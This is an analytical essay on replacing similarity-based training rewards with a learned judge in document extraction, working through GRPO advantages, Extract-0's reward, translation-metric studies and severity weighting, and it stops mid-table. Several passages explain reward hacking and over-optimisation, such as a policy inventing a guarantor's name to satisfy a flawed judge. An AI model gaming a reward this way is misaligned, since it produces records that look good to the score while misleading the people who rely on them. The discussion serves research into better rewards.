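# Replacing rule-based rewards with a learned judge in document extraction: can it capture which errors matter, and does it survive optimisation?

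## Document extraction, training rewards and the proposal for a learned judge

Document extraction turns a document, such as a contract, an invoice or a regulatory filing, into a structured record that software can use. Companies increasingly use language models for this, and some developers train those models by reinforcement learning. The model produces several records for a document, a program scores each one by its similarity to a reference answer, and training makes the high-scoring records more likely. But similarity does not always reflect how much an error matters. A few missing letters in a name can put a lender's claim on a debtor's property in doubt, while a dozen characters of reformatting may change nothing. In *Extract-0*, a paper about a small extraction model, Godoy (2025) suggested replacing the similarity score with a reward from a learned judge, a second model trained on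 assessments of extraction quality. Few researchers have tried this on extraction, so most of the evidence on whether it would work comes from mathematics, translation, speech recognition and radiology.

### One extraction task

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, define extraction as a function that takes a document and a schema and returns structured data. The schema is the user's list of fields, each with a name, a type and a description in ordinary language. Where the document has no answer for a field, the correct output is an explicit null. Take an invented loan agreement with this paragraph:

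> This agreement, dated 3 March 2025, is between Harbor Credit Union (the Lender) and John P. Smith (the Borrower). The Lender will advance 250,000 dollars, which the Borrower will repay in full by 3 March 2030.

A schema for it might have four fields. The last column holds the gold answer, the reference record used for scoring.

| Field | Type | Description | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| borrower_name | text | Full legal name of the borrower | John P. Smith |
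| principal | number | Amount lent, in dollars | 250000 |
| maturity_date | date | Last day for repayment | 2030-03-03 |
| guarantor_name | text | Full legal name of any guarantor | null |

Gold answers take a long time to produce. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, an unrelated benchmark that shares the name, report 67.9 hours of human annotation for 35 documents. Seven company filings with a 369-field schema took 56 of those hours.

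Even with a gold answer, what counts as correct depends on the field being extracted. Ferguson and colleagues give the example of a credit agreement, where the agreement number must match exactly, the principal amount can be rounded, and "ABC Corp" is as good as "ABC Corporation" for the borrower. A person's middle initial is harder to classify, because leaving it out looks as minor as shortening "Corporation" to "Corp", but the initial can help identify the person.

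### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For each document, the policy samples several records, which differ because sampling is random. Each record receives a numerical score called the reward. Training then updates the policy's weights to make records with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely.

A common way of deciding which records count as better is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems. GRPO compares each sample only with the other samples for the same prompt. If the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, a sample with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

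$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

A positive advantage raises a sample's probability, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the policy samples four records for the loan agreement, and the reward is the share of fields that match the gold answer exactly. The mean reward is 0.75, and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is about 0.177.

| Sample | Errors | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1.00 | +1.41 |
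| B | borrower is "John Smith" | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | principal is 25,000 | 0.75 | 0 |
| D | no maturity date, invented guarantor | 0.50 | −1.41 |

Groups are larger in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, and Godoy used eight per prompt. Godoy names GRPO as the algorithm but writes the advantage in a different form that depends on a learned estimate of future reward.

Adding the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't change the formula's result, so only differences between the samples' rewards affect training. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the rewards in a group are otherwise nearly equal. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after pretraining, Lambert (2025) treats this magnification as a bias of the method and notes a proposal to drop the division, which would weaken the signal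 from hard prompts where only a few samples succeed.

### Where the number comes from

The designer wants a record that serves its purpose. No program can measure that directly, so every reward used in training is a proxy.

The exact-match score above is a rule-based reward, meaning that a fixed program computes it. Such rewards are common in document parsing, the related task of transcribing whole pages into text and markup without a schema. *Infinity Parser* (2025) trains with GRPO on a reward that combines edit distance (the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another) with checks on layout and reading order. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly uses programs to analyse the text, formulas and tables of each sampled page. *DocPO* (2026), another parsing paper, calls reinforcement learning in this area nascent and notes that most models still learn by imitating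 reference outputs.

A similarity reward measures how close an extraction is to the gold answer. Edit distance does this with a simple rule. Other similarity rewards use an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The score is the closeness of the two lists. The embedding model stays frozen, and nobody has trained it on examples of good and bad extractions, so Godoy can class such a reward with "rule-based similarity metrics" even though it uses a neural network.

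A learned judge is a model that scores outputs. Some judges are reward models trained on assessments of quality. Others are general language models following written instructions, or verifiers that decide whether an answer agrees with a reference. Document parsing already has one example of a trained judge. According to *DocPO*, the table-recognition system MonkeyOCR v1.5 renders its output as an image, and a reward model compares that image with the original page, which removes the need for a human-written reference table. This comparison measures fidelity to the page but not the consequences of misreading a cell.

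### How a judge gets its opinions

The usual training data for a reward model are pairwise comparisons. An annotator sees two outputs for the same prompt and chooses the better one. The model gives each output a score, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

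where $\sigma$ converts the gap between the scores into a probability that the annotator would pick the chosen output. If the reward model scores the record with "John P. Smith" at 2 and the one with "John Smith" at 1, and the annotator preferred the former, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. With the scores the other way round the loss is 1.31, and the weights move further.

This loss does not record how much better the chosen output was, so a pair that differs by a missing initial and a pair that differs by a missing zero in the principal both enter as "first better than second". Lambert describes a variant that adds a margin for the strength of the preference. The developers of Llama 2 used it, but those of Llama 3 dropped it after seeing diminishing gains. Reward models can also learn from labels on single outputs, such as correct or incorrect, and these labels could also grade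 how serious an error is.

A prompted judge needs no comparisons. It is an existing language model that reads written instructions along with the output and returns a verdict. Ferguson and colleagues use one to decide whether two free-text values mean the same, and let experts add instructions for each field, for example that "Inc" equals "Incorporated". Zhang and colleagues rule out judges and, with few exceptions, require values to be equal after standardising dates and spacing. Changing a prompted judge only requires editing its prompt, but how it determines what matters in a contract depends entirely on that prompt and the model's earlier training. Lambert reports that prompted judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on tests of reward quality.

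### What training does to a proxy

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws, without the improvement it was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as training that shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward but a worse true reward. In extraction, if a judge's training data mostly paired full records with good marks, the judge might score a record higher for having no empty fields. A policy trained against that judge would then start inventing values, such as a guarantor's name, for fields that should be empty.

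The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In a training run, this takes the form of over-optimisation, where past some point the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy can still do well on new documents if they are scored with the proxy.

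Researchers usually track how far a run has gone by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an output sampled from the trained policy. If that policy gives a record probability 0.5 where the starting model gave it 0.25, the record contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the average. The divergence is zero when the two behave identically. Most training set-ups subtract a multiple of the divergence from the objective to limit how far the policy drifts from the starting model. This penalty is the same for harmful and useful changes of the same size.

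Rule-based rewards also have these problems. Wang and colleagues point out that programmatic checks are considered robust but are too narrow to deserve that reputation. Replacing a rule with a judge exchanges one set of flaws for another, so it is justified only if the judge's flaws are less harmful.

### The missing initial

Godoy trained the Extract-0 model with a reward that averages each field's similarity to the gold answer, using embeddings to compare most text. In the paper's limitations section, he notes that a model can get a high score for, for example, extracting "John Smith" where the document has "John P. Smith", although the initial may matter legally.

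Suppose, for illustration, that a similarity reward gives "John Smith" 0.96 in the name field of the loan agreement, and every other field keeps its score. Sample B's reward rises from 0.75 to 0.99, and the four samples' advantages become +0.93 for A, +0.88 for B, −0.29 for C and −1.51 for D. The training update now encourages B, which lacks the initial, almost as strongly as A, which is perfect.

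This depends on the other samples in the group. In a group of three perfect records and one "John Smith", the same gap of 0.01 is the only difference, and the formula turns it into an advantage of −1.73 for the faulty record. A similarity reward can therefore teach a policy to keep the initial once its other errors have become rare. Until then, larger errors in the group obscure the effect of the missing initial.

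Going back to exact match does not solve the problem, because it gave the lost initial and the tenfold error in the principal the same reward. It would also penalise "John P Smith" just as much for the missing full stop.

Godoy cites no case in which an initial mattered, but courts have decided similar ones. In *Memorandum Opinion on Movant's Motion for Adequate Protection* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Georgia, 2021), Regions Bank had registered its claim on a debtor's property under "Darren E. Bryant", while his driving licence had "Darren Eugene Bryant". Georgia law requires the name on the licence, and a standard search under that name did not find the bank's filing. The bank argued that a search omitting the middle name would have found it, but the court ruled the filing seriously misleading and refused the bank the protection it had requested. It left the final validity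 of the claim to a later proceeding. No extraction model was involved, and the middle name was shortened to an initial rather than the initial being dropped, but the difference in the text is about as small. The short form might have done no harm in other uses of the same record, which suggests that the seriousness of an error depends as much on how the record is used as on the text.

Godoy proposes two remedies. One is a hierarchical reward function that weights each extraction error by its downstream impact, meaning how much the error changes the decision or task that relies on the record. The other is a learned reward from a specialised language model trained on a large annotated corpus of extraction quality assessments. This model might pick up subtleties that similarity metrics miss. The paper leaves both remedies to future work.

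Weighting errors requires someone to decide in advance which ones are serious and write that down as a rule. A learned judge could in principle generalise from examples to errors nobody listed, but only if the annotators graded errors by their consequences. An annotator asked about "quality" may well treat "John Smith" as nearly correct, and a judge trained on such labels would have the same fault as the similarity score.

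Whether a judge would help depends on whether it can learn to tell serious errors from harmless ones, and whether it can still do so once a policy trains against it. The first question can be tested on a fixed set of labelled records, and the judge's agreement with those labels is its static accuracy. High static accuracy does not settle the second question, because the labelled records came from models that had never been trained against this judge, and training changes which records the policy produces. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation as pushing a policy towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable. Under a similarity reward, the gold answer always earns the maximum, so no other record can beat it. A learned judge does not guarantee this, and training will move the policy towards whatever records the judge scores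 highest.

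## What a similarity reward measures and which errors it misses

A similarity reward gives a perfect record the maximum score, but most sampled records are imperfect, and training depends on how the reward ranks them. Extract-0's formula is simple enough that we can work out by hand which errors lower the reward a lot and which barely change it.

### Extract-0's reward, field by field

For a schema with $n$ fields, Godoy compares each extracted value $e_k$ with its gold value $g_k$ and averages the similarity scores:

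$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{sim}(e_k, g_k)$$

The model writes its records in JSON, a text format. An output that is not valid JSON gets zero, as does a record that lacks a required field. Otherwise, each field's score depends on its type.

| Type | Rule | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | cosine similarity of embeddings | "John Smith" for "John P. Smith" | high |
| Number | 1 minus the relative error, with a minimum of 0 | 10,500 for 10,000 | 0.95 |
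| Date | halves for every 365 days of error | 2 April 2030 for 3 March 2030 | 0.94 |
| True or false | exact match | true for false | 0 |
| List | best one-to-one matching of items | two of three guarantors | 0.80 |

For text, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embedding vectors $u$ and $v$, which come from a small embedding model called MiniLM. The cosine equals $u \cdot v / (\|u\| \, \|v\|)$ and is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Godoy chose this over exact matching because a document's content can often be written in several equally valid ways.

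The date rule gives $0.5^{30/365}$, or about 0.94, to a date that is 30 days off. A repayment date that is wrong by a full year still scores 0.5. A month's error could make a loan look current when it is in default, but it lowers the field's score by only 0.06. The number rule also gives high scores to small numerical errors. An interest rate of 5.52% where the contract has 5.25%, a swap of two digits, scores 0.95. A lost zero lowers the score much more, with 25,000 for 250,000 scoring only 0.10.

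Lists follow a formula of their own. The program pairs each extracted item in $P$ with at most one gold item in $G$, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity and ignoring pairs at or below 0.35. The score is

$$\text{sim}_{\text{list}}(P, G) = \frac{2 \sum_{(i,j) \in M} s_{ij}}{|P| + |G|}$$

where $M$ is the set of pairs and $s_{ij}$ the similarity within a pair. Suppose a loan has three guarantors. Leaving one out gives $2 \times 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.80$. Replacing that guarantor with a different person, whose name happens to have a cosine of 0.5 with the right one, gives $2 \times 2.5 / (3 + 3) = 0.83$. So naming the wrong guarantor can pay better than naming none, although a lender might well prefer the gap, which is easier to notice.

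The rule about required fields also rewards a policy for guessing a value it cannot find rather than leaving the field out. Omitting a required field loses the record's entire score, while a wrong value loses at most that field's share of the average.

### A ten-field record

In a hypothetical loan record, nine of the ten fields are perfect. The embedding model gives "John Smith" a cosine of 0.95 with "John P. Smith", and gives "funds for day-to-day operations" a cosine of 0.70 with "working capital", the gold answer for the loan's purpose. These two cosines are invented for the arithmetic, but the other two scores follow from Godoy's rules.

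| The one imperfect field | Field score | Record's reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower's initial missing | 0.95 (assumed) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Fee of 10,500 for 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Repayment date 30 days off | 0.94 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| Harmless paraphrase of the purpose | 0.70 (assumed) | 0.970 | 0.030 |

The paraphrase lowers the score six times as much as the lost initial, and more than the other three errors combined. A record with the wrong name, fee and date would score about 0.984, and one with only the paraphrase would score 0.970. If these two records were the whole group in GRPO, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and the update would favour the record with three real errors.

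The factor of six depends on the assumed cosines, and would be two if the paraphrase's cosine were 0.90. The order reverses only if the embedding model places the paraphrase closer to the gold answer than it places the shortened name. The problem is smaller where gold answers copy the document's wording, because a policy can avoid the paraphrase penalty by copying too, and a policy that copies names will keep the initial.

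Adding fields to a schema shrinks each error's effect on this kind of average but doesn't change the ratio between two errors. In the 369-field schema that Ferguson and colleagues used for company filings, a completely wrong value would lower the average by 0.003, whether the field held total debt or a fax number.

### What Extract-0's improvement consists of

Godoy tested the model on 1,000 extraction tasks held out of training. Its mean reward was 0.507 after supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate gold answers, and 0.573 after reinforcement learning. Two general-purpose OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3, scored 0.457 and 0.464.

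These numbers are the training reward, computed on new documents. Godoy trained Extract-0 to raise this score, while the OpenAI models had no such training. The test tasks also came from the same synthetic pipeline as the 280,128 training examples, so Extract-0 had learned that pipeline's patterns, some of which are odd. In one training example printed in the paper, the schema specifies a single text value for "entity_name", but the gold answer is a list of three names. The comparison shows that training raised the reward on unseen tasks, but it is not independent evidence that the records became more useful. Document parsing has the same problem. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) describes a parser whose training rewards are also its evaluation metrics.

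Part of the gain also has little to do with the field values, because the share of outputs that were valid JSON rose from 79.9% to 89.0% during reinforcement learning. If invalid outputs score zero, the mean reward $R$ equals the valid share $v$ times the average reward $q$ among valid outputs, so $q = R / v$.

| Stage | Mean reward $R$ | Valid JSON $v$ | $q = R/v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.232 | 42.7% | 0.543 |
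| After supervised tuning | 0.507 | 79.9% | 0.635 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.573 | 89.0% | 0.644 |

The average reward among valid outputs rose by only 0.009. If it had stayed at 0.635 while validity improved, the mean reward would still have reached $0.890 \times 0.635 = 0.565$. By this estimate, the increase in validly formatted outputs accounts for about seven-eighths of the gain from reinforcement learning.

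The calculation assumes that only invalid outputs score zero, but valid records with a missing required field also do. If such records made up 5% of valid outputs before reinforcement learning and 3% after, the averages for complete records would be 0.668 and 0.664, and the values themselves would have become slightly worse. The calculation could also understate the improvement, because the newly valid outputs may come from harder documents and lower the later average. If they scored 0.50 on average, and every task that already gave valid output continued to do so, the average for those tasks would have risen from 0.635 to 0.660. Godoy's published averages don't show which of these happened.

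Reinforcement learning may also have taught the model to be brief. Godoy capped outputs at 532 tokens (word fragments) in this phase, and a record cut off at the cap is unlikely to be valid JSON. Valid output is valuable because software cannot read a broken record, but a model can learn to produce it without learning to extract details such as middle initials correctly.

### Closeness and usefulness in translation

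*Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2022) tested whether scores of this kind predict what happens when someone uses a translation. It examined nine metrics on three tasks: turning questions about flights into database queries, finding the answer to a question in a paragraph, and tracking what a customer wanted in a conversation about bookings.

For each task they had a model trained on English. They kept the examples that the model handled correctly in English, and then gave it machine translations of the same examples from other languages. If the model now failed, they recorded a breakdown and attributed it to the translation. Each metric scored the translations, and a threshold chosen on separate data turned the scores into verdicts of good or bad. They compared these verdicts with the breakdowns using the Matthews correlation coefficient,

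$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where $TP$ counts translations that the metric accepted and the task model handled, $TN$ those that it rejected and that caused a breakdown, and $FP$ and $FN$ the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A perfect metric gets 1 and a random one about 0. If half the translations caused breakdowns and the metric rejected half of them all, an MCC of 0.25 would mean that it was right 62.5% of the time.

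| Metric | What it uses | Flight queries | Question answering | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | overlap of character sequences | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| BERTScore | closeness of embeddings | 0.205 | 0.127 | 0.071 |
| COMET-DA | training on human quality ratings | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| COMET-MQM | the same, then experts' lists of errors | 0.132 | 0.027 | 0.204 |
| UniTE | training on human ratings and synthetic data | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |

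All nine metrics stayed below 0.3 on every task, which Moghe and colleagues consider negligible. A majority vote of the best three did little better.

BERTScore is the metric most similar to Extract-0's text similarity, so its poor result is unsurprising. The COMET and UniTE results are more worrying for Godoy's proposal, because these metrics are learned judges trained on human assessments of quality, yet they clearly beat the simpler metrics only on bookings. COMET-MQM was trained on experts' grades of each error's severity under general translation guidelines, and it did worse than COMET-DA on all three tasks. General quality assessments do not seem to carry over to a particular use. Moghe and colleagues still recommend collecting detailed error labels, because developers could then train on the errors that matter for their own application.

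The individual mistakes resemble Godoy's example. One translation of a flight request left out "United Airlines", but COMET-DA gave it 0.51, far above the threshold of −0.028. A correct translation, "Sunday afternoon from Miami to Cleveland", scored −0.1 and was rejected. In the booking task, the metric often missed the mistranslation of "Leicester" as "Lester", which sends the search to the wrong place. When Moghe and colleagues checked samples of wrongly rejected translations by hand, they found no error in 49% to 73% of them, depending on the task. Many used a synonym or a paraphrase. How much an error mattered also varied with the task. Clumsy grammar led to wrong answers in question answering but did little harm in the other two tasks, and the words omitted from the booking conversations were often only pleasantries.

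The low correlations are partly due to the task models, and would probably have been somewhat higher with more robust ones. In the flight task, the query model failed on a translation that used "direct" where the English had "nonstop". Faults of this kind accounted for 25% of the errors examined in that task, 20% in question answering and 5% in bookings. The tasks also required exact matches, and most of the languages had plentiful data.

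### Later tests, and a result that seems to disagree

Two studies from 2026 found much the same with newer systems. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) translated 360 short texts, each about one person, and asked native speakers how many people each translation described. A pronoun of the wrong gender can make one person look like two. In Romanian, EuroLLM 22B and Gemma 3 12B had nearly equal quality scores (85.6 and 85.4), but the count was right for 77.8% of EuroLLM's translations and 88.1% of Gemma's. Errors in the number of people can have serious consequences, and the paper cites news reports of rejected asylum applications in which "I" had become "we".

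In another experiment by the same team, AI players negotiated through a translator in a version of the board game Diplomacy. Translators sometimes added a preface such as "here is the translation". These prefaces had a correlation of −0.93 with the learned quality metric and 0.03 with failed moves. Turning "disarmament" into "armament" had a correlation of only 0.08 with the metric, but 0.32 with failed moves. The metric was very sensitive to a flaw that hardly affected the game, but barely responded to a reversal of meaning. The evidence is thin, with 46 such reversals, one metric and correlations over 75 data points, so it does not establish that the reversals caused the failures.

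Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, scored translated film dialogue against checklists of what each line had to convey. Within the output of a single system, the correlation between four existing metrics and the checklist scores fell sharply as systems became more capable. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong general model, 10.3% to 12.2% of the translations in a metric's top quarter met no more than 60% of the checklist. Pooling weak and strong systems made every metric look better, because all of them could detect gross failures. A language model judged whether translations met the checklists, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators, so the checklist score is itself a proxy.

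This matters for reinforcement learning because GRPO compares samples from one policy on one prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within a single system's outputs. If extraction behaves like translation, that correlation weakens as the policy improves.

By contrast, *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports strong correlations between translation scores and success on other tasks. For one model, Phi-4, the median correlation was 0.87 to 0.91 with three learned metrics, and 0.79 with BLEU, which counts matching word sequences. Each data point was a language, so the result shows that a model which translates well into a language also tends to do well on tests in that language. Averaging over many sentences hides which ones were translated badly. A developer could reasonably use such scores to choose between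 models, but a training reward has to judge one output at a time.

Human ratings can miss usefulness too. In *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for AI agents, people rated translated tasks for accuracy of meaning, fluency and formatting. None of these ratings meaningfully predicted whether an agent could still solve the task. Ratings of whether the translation kept enough information to answer were better predictors.

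A similarity reward could work better for extraction than for translation, because fields are short and many have a single right answer. Radiology is a closer comparison, since researchers there have checked metrics against clinicians' labels of errors.

### What extraction systems reward in 2026

Several recent systems leave embeddings out of the reward and count correct items. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision $p$ (the share of extracted items that are right) and recall $r$ (the share of gold items found):

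$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

*EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to event extraction, where a model finds the word that signals an event, classifies the event and lists its participants. Fixed programs compute all six parts of the reward. It checks that the output parses, measures F1 against the gold answer, and verifies that extracted phrases appear word for word in the source. The other three parts penalise surplus items, reward coverage, and give partial credit for phrases that are slightly too long.

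These rules would catch the missing initial, because "John Smith" does not exactly match the gold answer and does not occur in a document that has "John P. Smith". But F1 counts every participant equally, so dropping the initial lowers the score as much as naming an unrelated person. Adjali and colleagues also rescale each part of the reward separately within a group before adding the parts together. This prevents one part from dominating, but it weights kinds of error by statistics rather than by their consequences.

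Across seven datasets, a reward based only on F1 and format gave an average score of 27.36, and adding four more rewards raised it to 30.79. About two-thirds of that improvement came from a single news dataset, and two datasets got slightly worse. The sampling also varied the irrelevant event types shown in the prompts within a group, so that rewards differed more often. This had a larger effect than the four extra rewards, and removing it cut the score to 22.54.

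The error counts are more informative than the averages. Compared with a reward based only on F1 and format, every richer reward reduced surplus participants (by 2,086 to 3,917) but increased missing ones (by 430 to 2,422). The word-for-word check caused the largest increase in missing participants. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether the user would rather delete false entries or find missing ones, and the reward does not account for that preference.

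*LA-RL* (You, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to extract entities and the relations between them, name its own errors from a fixed list (such as a missing relation or reversed arguments), and then revise. The first-stage reward is entity F1 plus twice the relation F1 plus half the format score. The second stage adds the relation F1 of the first attempt. Relation F1 rose from 59.58 with supervised tuning to 66.26 on scientific papers like those used in training, and from 36.81 to 56.68 on a test set outside that distribution. The error list records the type of each mistake but not how much it matters, and the reward gives every relation the same double weight.

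LA-RL builds on the system in *Beyond path selection* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2025). That system's reward combines F1 with overlap of phrases, cited evidence and a bonus for reasoning that follows certain patterns, with wording such as "leads to". A policy could probably earn some of that bonus by writing the expected words, so rules like this carry their own risk of reward hacking.

Designers also disagree about how heavily to penalise broken structure. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026), on a parser for Japanese documents, sets the reward to zero for output that is truncated or cannot be parsed. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), which covers Thai and other languages, subtracts 0.1 from a multiplier for each type of structural fault, down to a minimum of 0.6.

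Such rules remain popular because they are cheap and suit structural errors, which a program can measure directly. Godoy spent 56 dollars on reinforcement learning, using one graphics processor and a small frozen embedding model. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* gives an example of a structural error: a table whose text is mostly right but whose cells are wrongly arranged.

Similarity rewards are also reproducible, because the same record and gold answer always produce the same score. Prompted language models are less dependable. Mohammed and colleagues first tried using language models to count the people in each text, but the counts changed with the phrasing of the prompt, so they turned to human annotators. When Haznitrama and Oh kept the content of checklist questions but reversed the expected answers, the accuracy of one candidate judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 96.6% to 38.6%.

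Rules are also transparent. Before any training, anyone can calculate from Godoy's formula how much a late date or a wrong guarantor will lower the score. A designer who knows that borrowers' names must match exactly can change the rule for that field, or add severity weights to the average, and immediately see how the scores change.

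## Building consequences into the reward without a learned judge

A designer who already knows which errors matter can build that knowledge into the reward. The easiest way is to give some fields more weight in the average. A finer-grained reward can penalise wrong, missing and invented values separately, and unit tests can check details inside a field. A designer can also avoid defining a good record, and instead reward the policy when the record works in its intended task.

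### Severity weights

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, sorts fields into five criticality classes. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | cosmetic, no effect on meaning | |
| C1 | descriptive, low impact | |
| C2 | relevant to operations | a date in a search index |
| C3 | financially material, or needed to identify someone | |
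| C4 | critical for safety, compliance or law | a date that determines a filing deadline |

The two dates in the table could be the same field of the same record, so whoever assigns the classes has to know what the record is for. Each field $f$ also gets a severity weight $w_f$. If $e_f$ is the field's error, from 0 for correct to 1 for completely wrong, the weighted loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_f w_f e_f}{\sum_f w_f}$$

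and a training reward could simply be $1 - L$. Lonkar prescribes no particular weights. The people responsible for the workflow should choose them, and should do so before they see any test results.

In the previous section's ten-field loan record, a harmless paraphrase lowered the reward six times as much as dropping the borrower's initial. Suppose the designer now gives the name a weight of 20 and each of the other nine fields a weight of 1, so the weights total 29. The cosines for text are again invented.

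| The one imperfect field | Field score | Loss, equal weights | Loss, name weighted 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John Smith" for "John P. Smith" | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Harmless paraphrase of the purpose | 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Fee of 10,500 for 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| "Smith, John P." for "John P. Smith" | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.069 |

The weight has the effect the designer wanted on the first two rows. The penalty for the lost initial is now more than three times the penalty for the paraphrase. The penalty for the wrong fee has fallen, but the designer can fix that by raising the fee's weight too.

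The last row is harder to fix. Writing the surname first is harmless, yet the reward penalises it twice as much as losing the initial. Changing the field's weight doesn't alter that ratio, because both errors are in the same field. If a GRPO group contained only these two records, training would favour "John Smith". Field weights can make the name matter more than the purpose of the loan, but they cannot separate harmful from harmless variation within the name.

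### Dilution and gates

Lonkar also warns that many correct minor fields can dilute one critical error. With ten fields, a completely wrong name lowers the score by $20/29$, or 0.69. In a schema of 369 fields, like the one for company filings, the same weight of 20 lowers it by only $20/388$, or 0.05. A record with the wrong name and everything else perfect would score 0.948, while a record with the right name and 0.94 in every other field would rank lower, at 0.943. The paper proves that any weighted average allows some reversal of this kind. Raising the name's weight removes this reversal but makes the other 368 fields count for less.

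The paper's remedy is a set of hard gates, which a system passes only if its average score is high enough and its error rate on each critical item, such as amounts, signs and identifiers, stays below a fixed limit. The limit applies to an upper confidence bound, because a sample without errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If $n$ independent critical fields show no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Getting this bound below one in a thousand takes about 2,995 fields, and more if many come from the same supplier's template.

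These gates are meant for deciding whether to deploy a system, and using them as a training reward can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. The obvious version gives a record zero if any critical field is wrong, as Extract-0 already does for invalid JSON. Suppose a record has ten critical fields and the policy gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. Only 11% of its outputs pass. In a group of eight samples, all eight fail about 40% of the time, so every reward is zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the document. A gate therefore works best on a policy that already gets most critical fields right. Early in training, weights give a more useful signal because they still reward partial improvement.

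### Separate penalties for different mistakes

A weight also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. In many workflows a missing value is a nuisance, but an invented one is worse because it goes unnoticed.

Radiology offers a test of severity weights in actual training. Du, Yang and Li (2025), in *RadHiera*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO to write reports on medical images. Such a report has a Findings section, which describes the image, and an Impression section, which gives the diagnosis. A frozen classifier lists the conditions named in the generated Impression and in the reference one, and the reward compares the lists:

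$$r_{\text{imp}} = \sum_c w_c \left( \text{TP}_c - \text{FN}_c - \text{FP}_c \right)$$

For each condition $c$, TP is 1 if the model correctly reports it, FN is 1 if the model misses it, and FP is 1 if the model reports it wrongly. The other two terms are then 0, and all three are 0 if neither text mentions the condition. Critical conditions such as a collapsed lung get a larger weight $w_c$, although the paper does not give the values. The classifier is a neural network, but it only identifies the conditions in each text, and the fixed weights determine how much each condition counts.

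Under this formula, the weight $w_c$ does not affect how probable a condition must be before the policy should report it. If the policy assigns probability $p$ to the condition, the expected reward is $w_c(2p - 1)$ for reporting it and $-w_c p$ for omitting it, so reporting is better whenever $p$ is above one third. This threshold is the same for a collapsed lung and a trivial finding, even though a doctor would want to hear about a possible collapsed lung at a much lower probability. To lower the threshold for dangerous conditions, the designer would have to penalise misses more than false alarms. If the penalty for missing a collapsed lung were 5, and the reward for a correct report and the penalty for a false alarm both stayed at 1, the threshold would fall to one seventh.

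On MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, adding the severity reward to the other rewards raised F1 on diagnoses from 0.368 to 0.394. The share of reports whose Impression named only conditions also found in the Findings rose from 0.789 to 0.851. But when Du and colleagues trained a model with the severity reward and without the reward for consistency between the two sections, its F1 was 0.359, below the 0.368 achieved with general rewards for language and facts alone. They did not test equal weights or count severe errors separately, so the improvement could come from matching diagnoses at all rather than from weighting them.

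In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) come closest to the loan example. They built ReceiptBench, a collection of 10,656 receipts, tickets and hotel bills with 19 fields each, and trained models on it with a reward that treats four situations differently.

| Gold answer | Extraction | Reward for the field |
|---|---|---|
| has a value | has a value | similarity, from 0 to 1 |
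| has a value | empty | 0 |
| empty | empty | 0.3 |
| empty | has a value | −0.5 |

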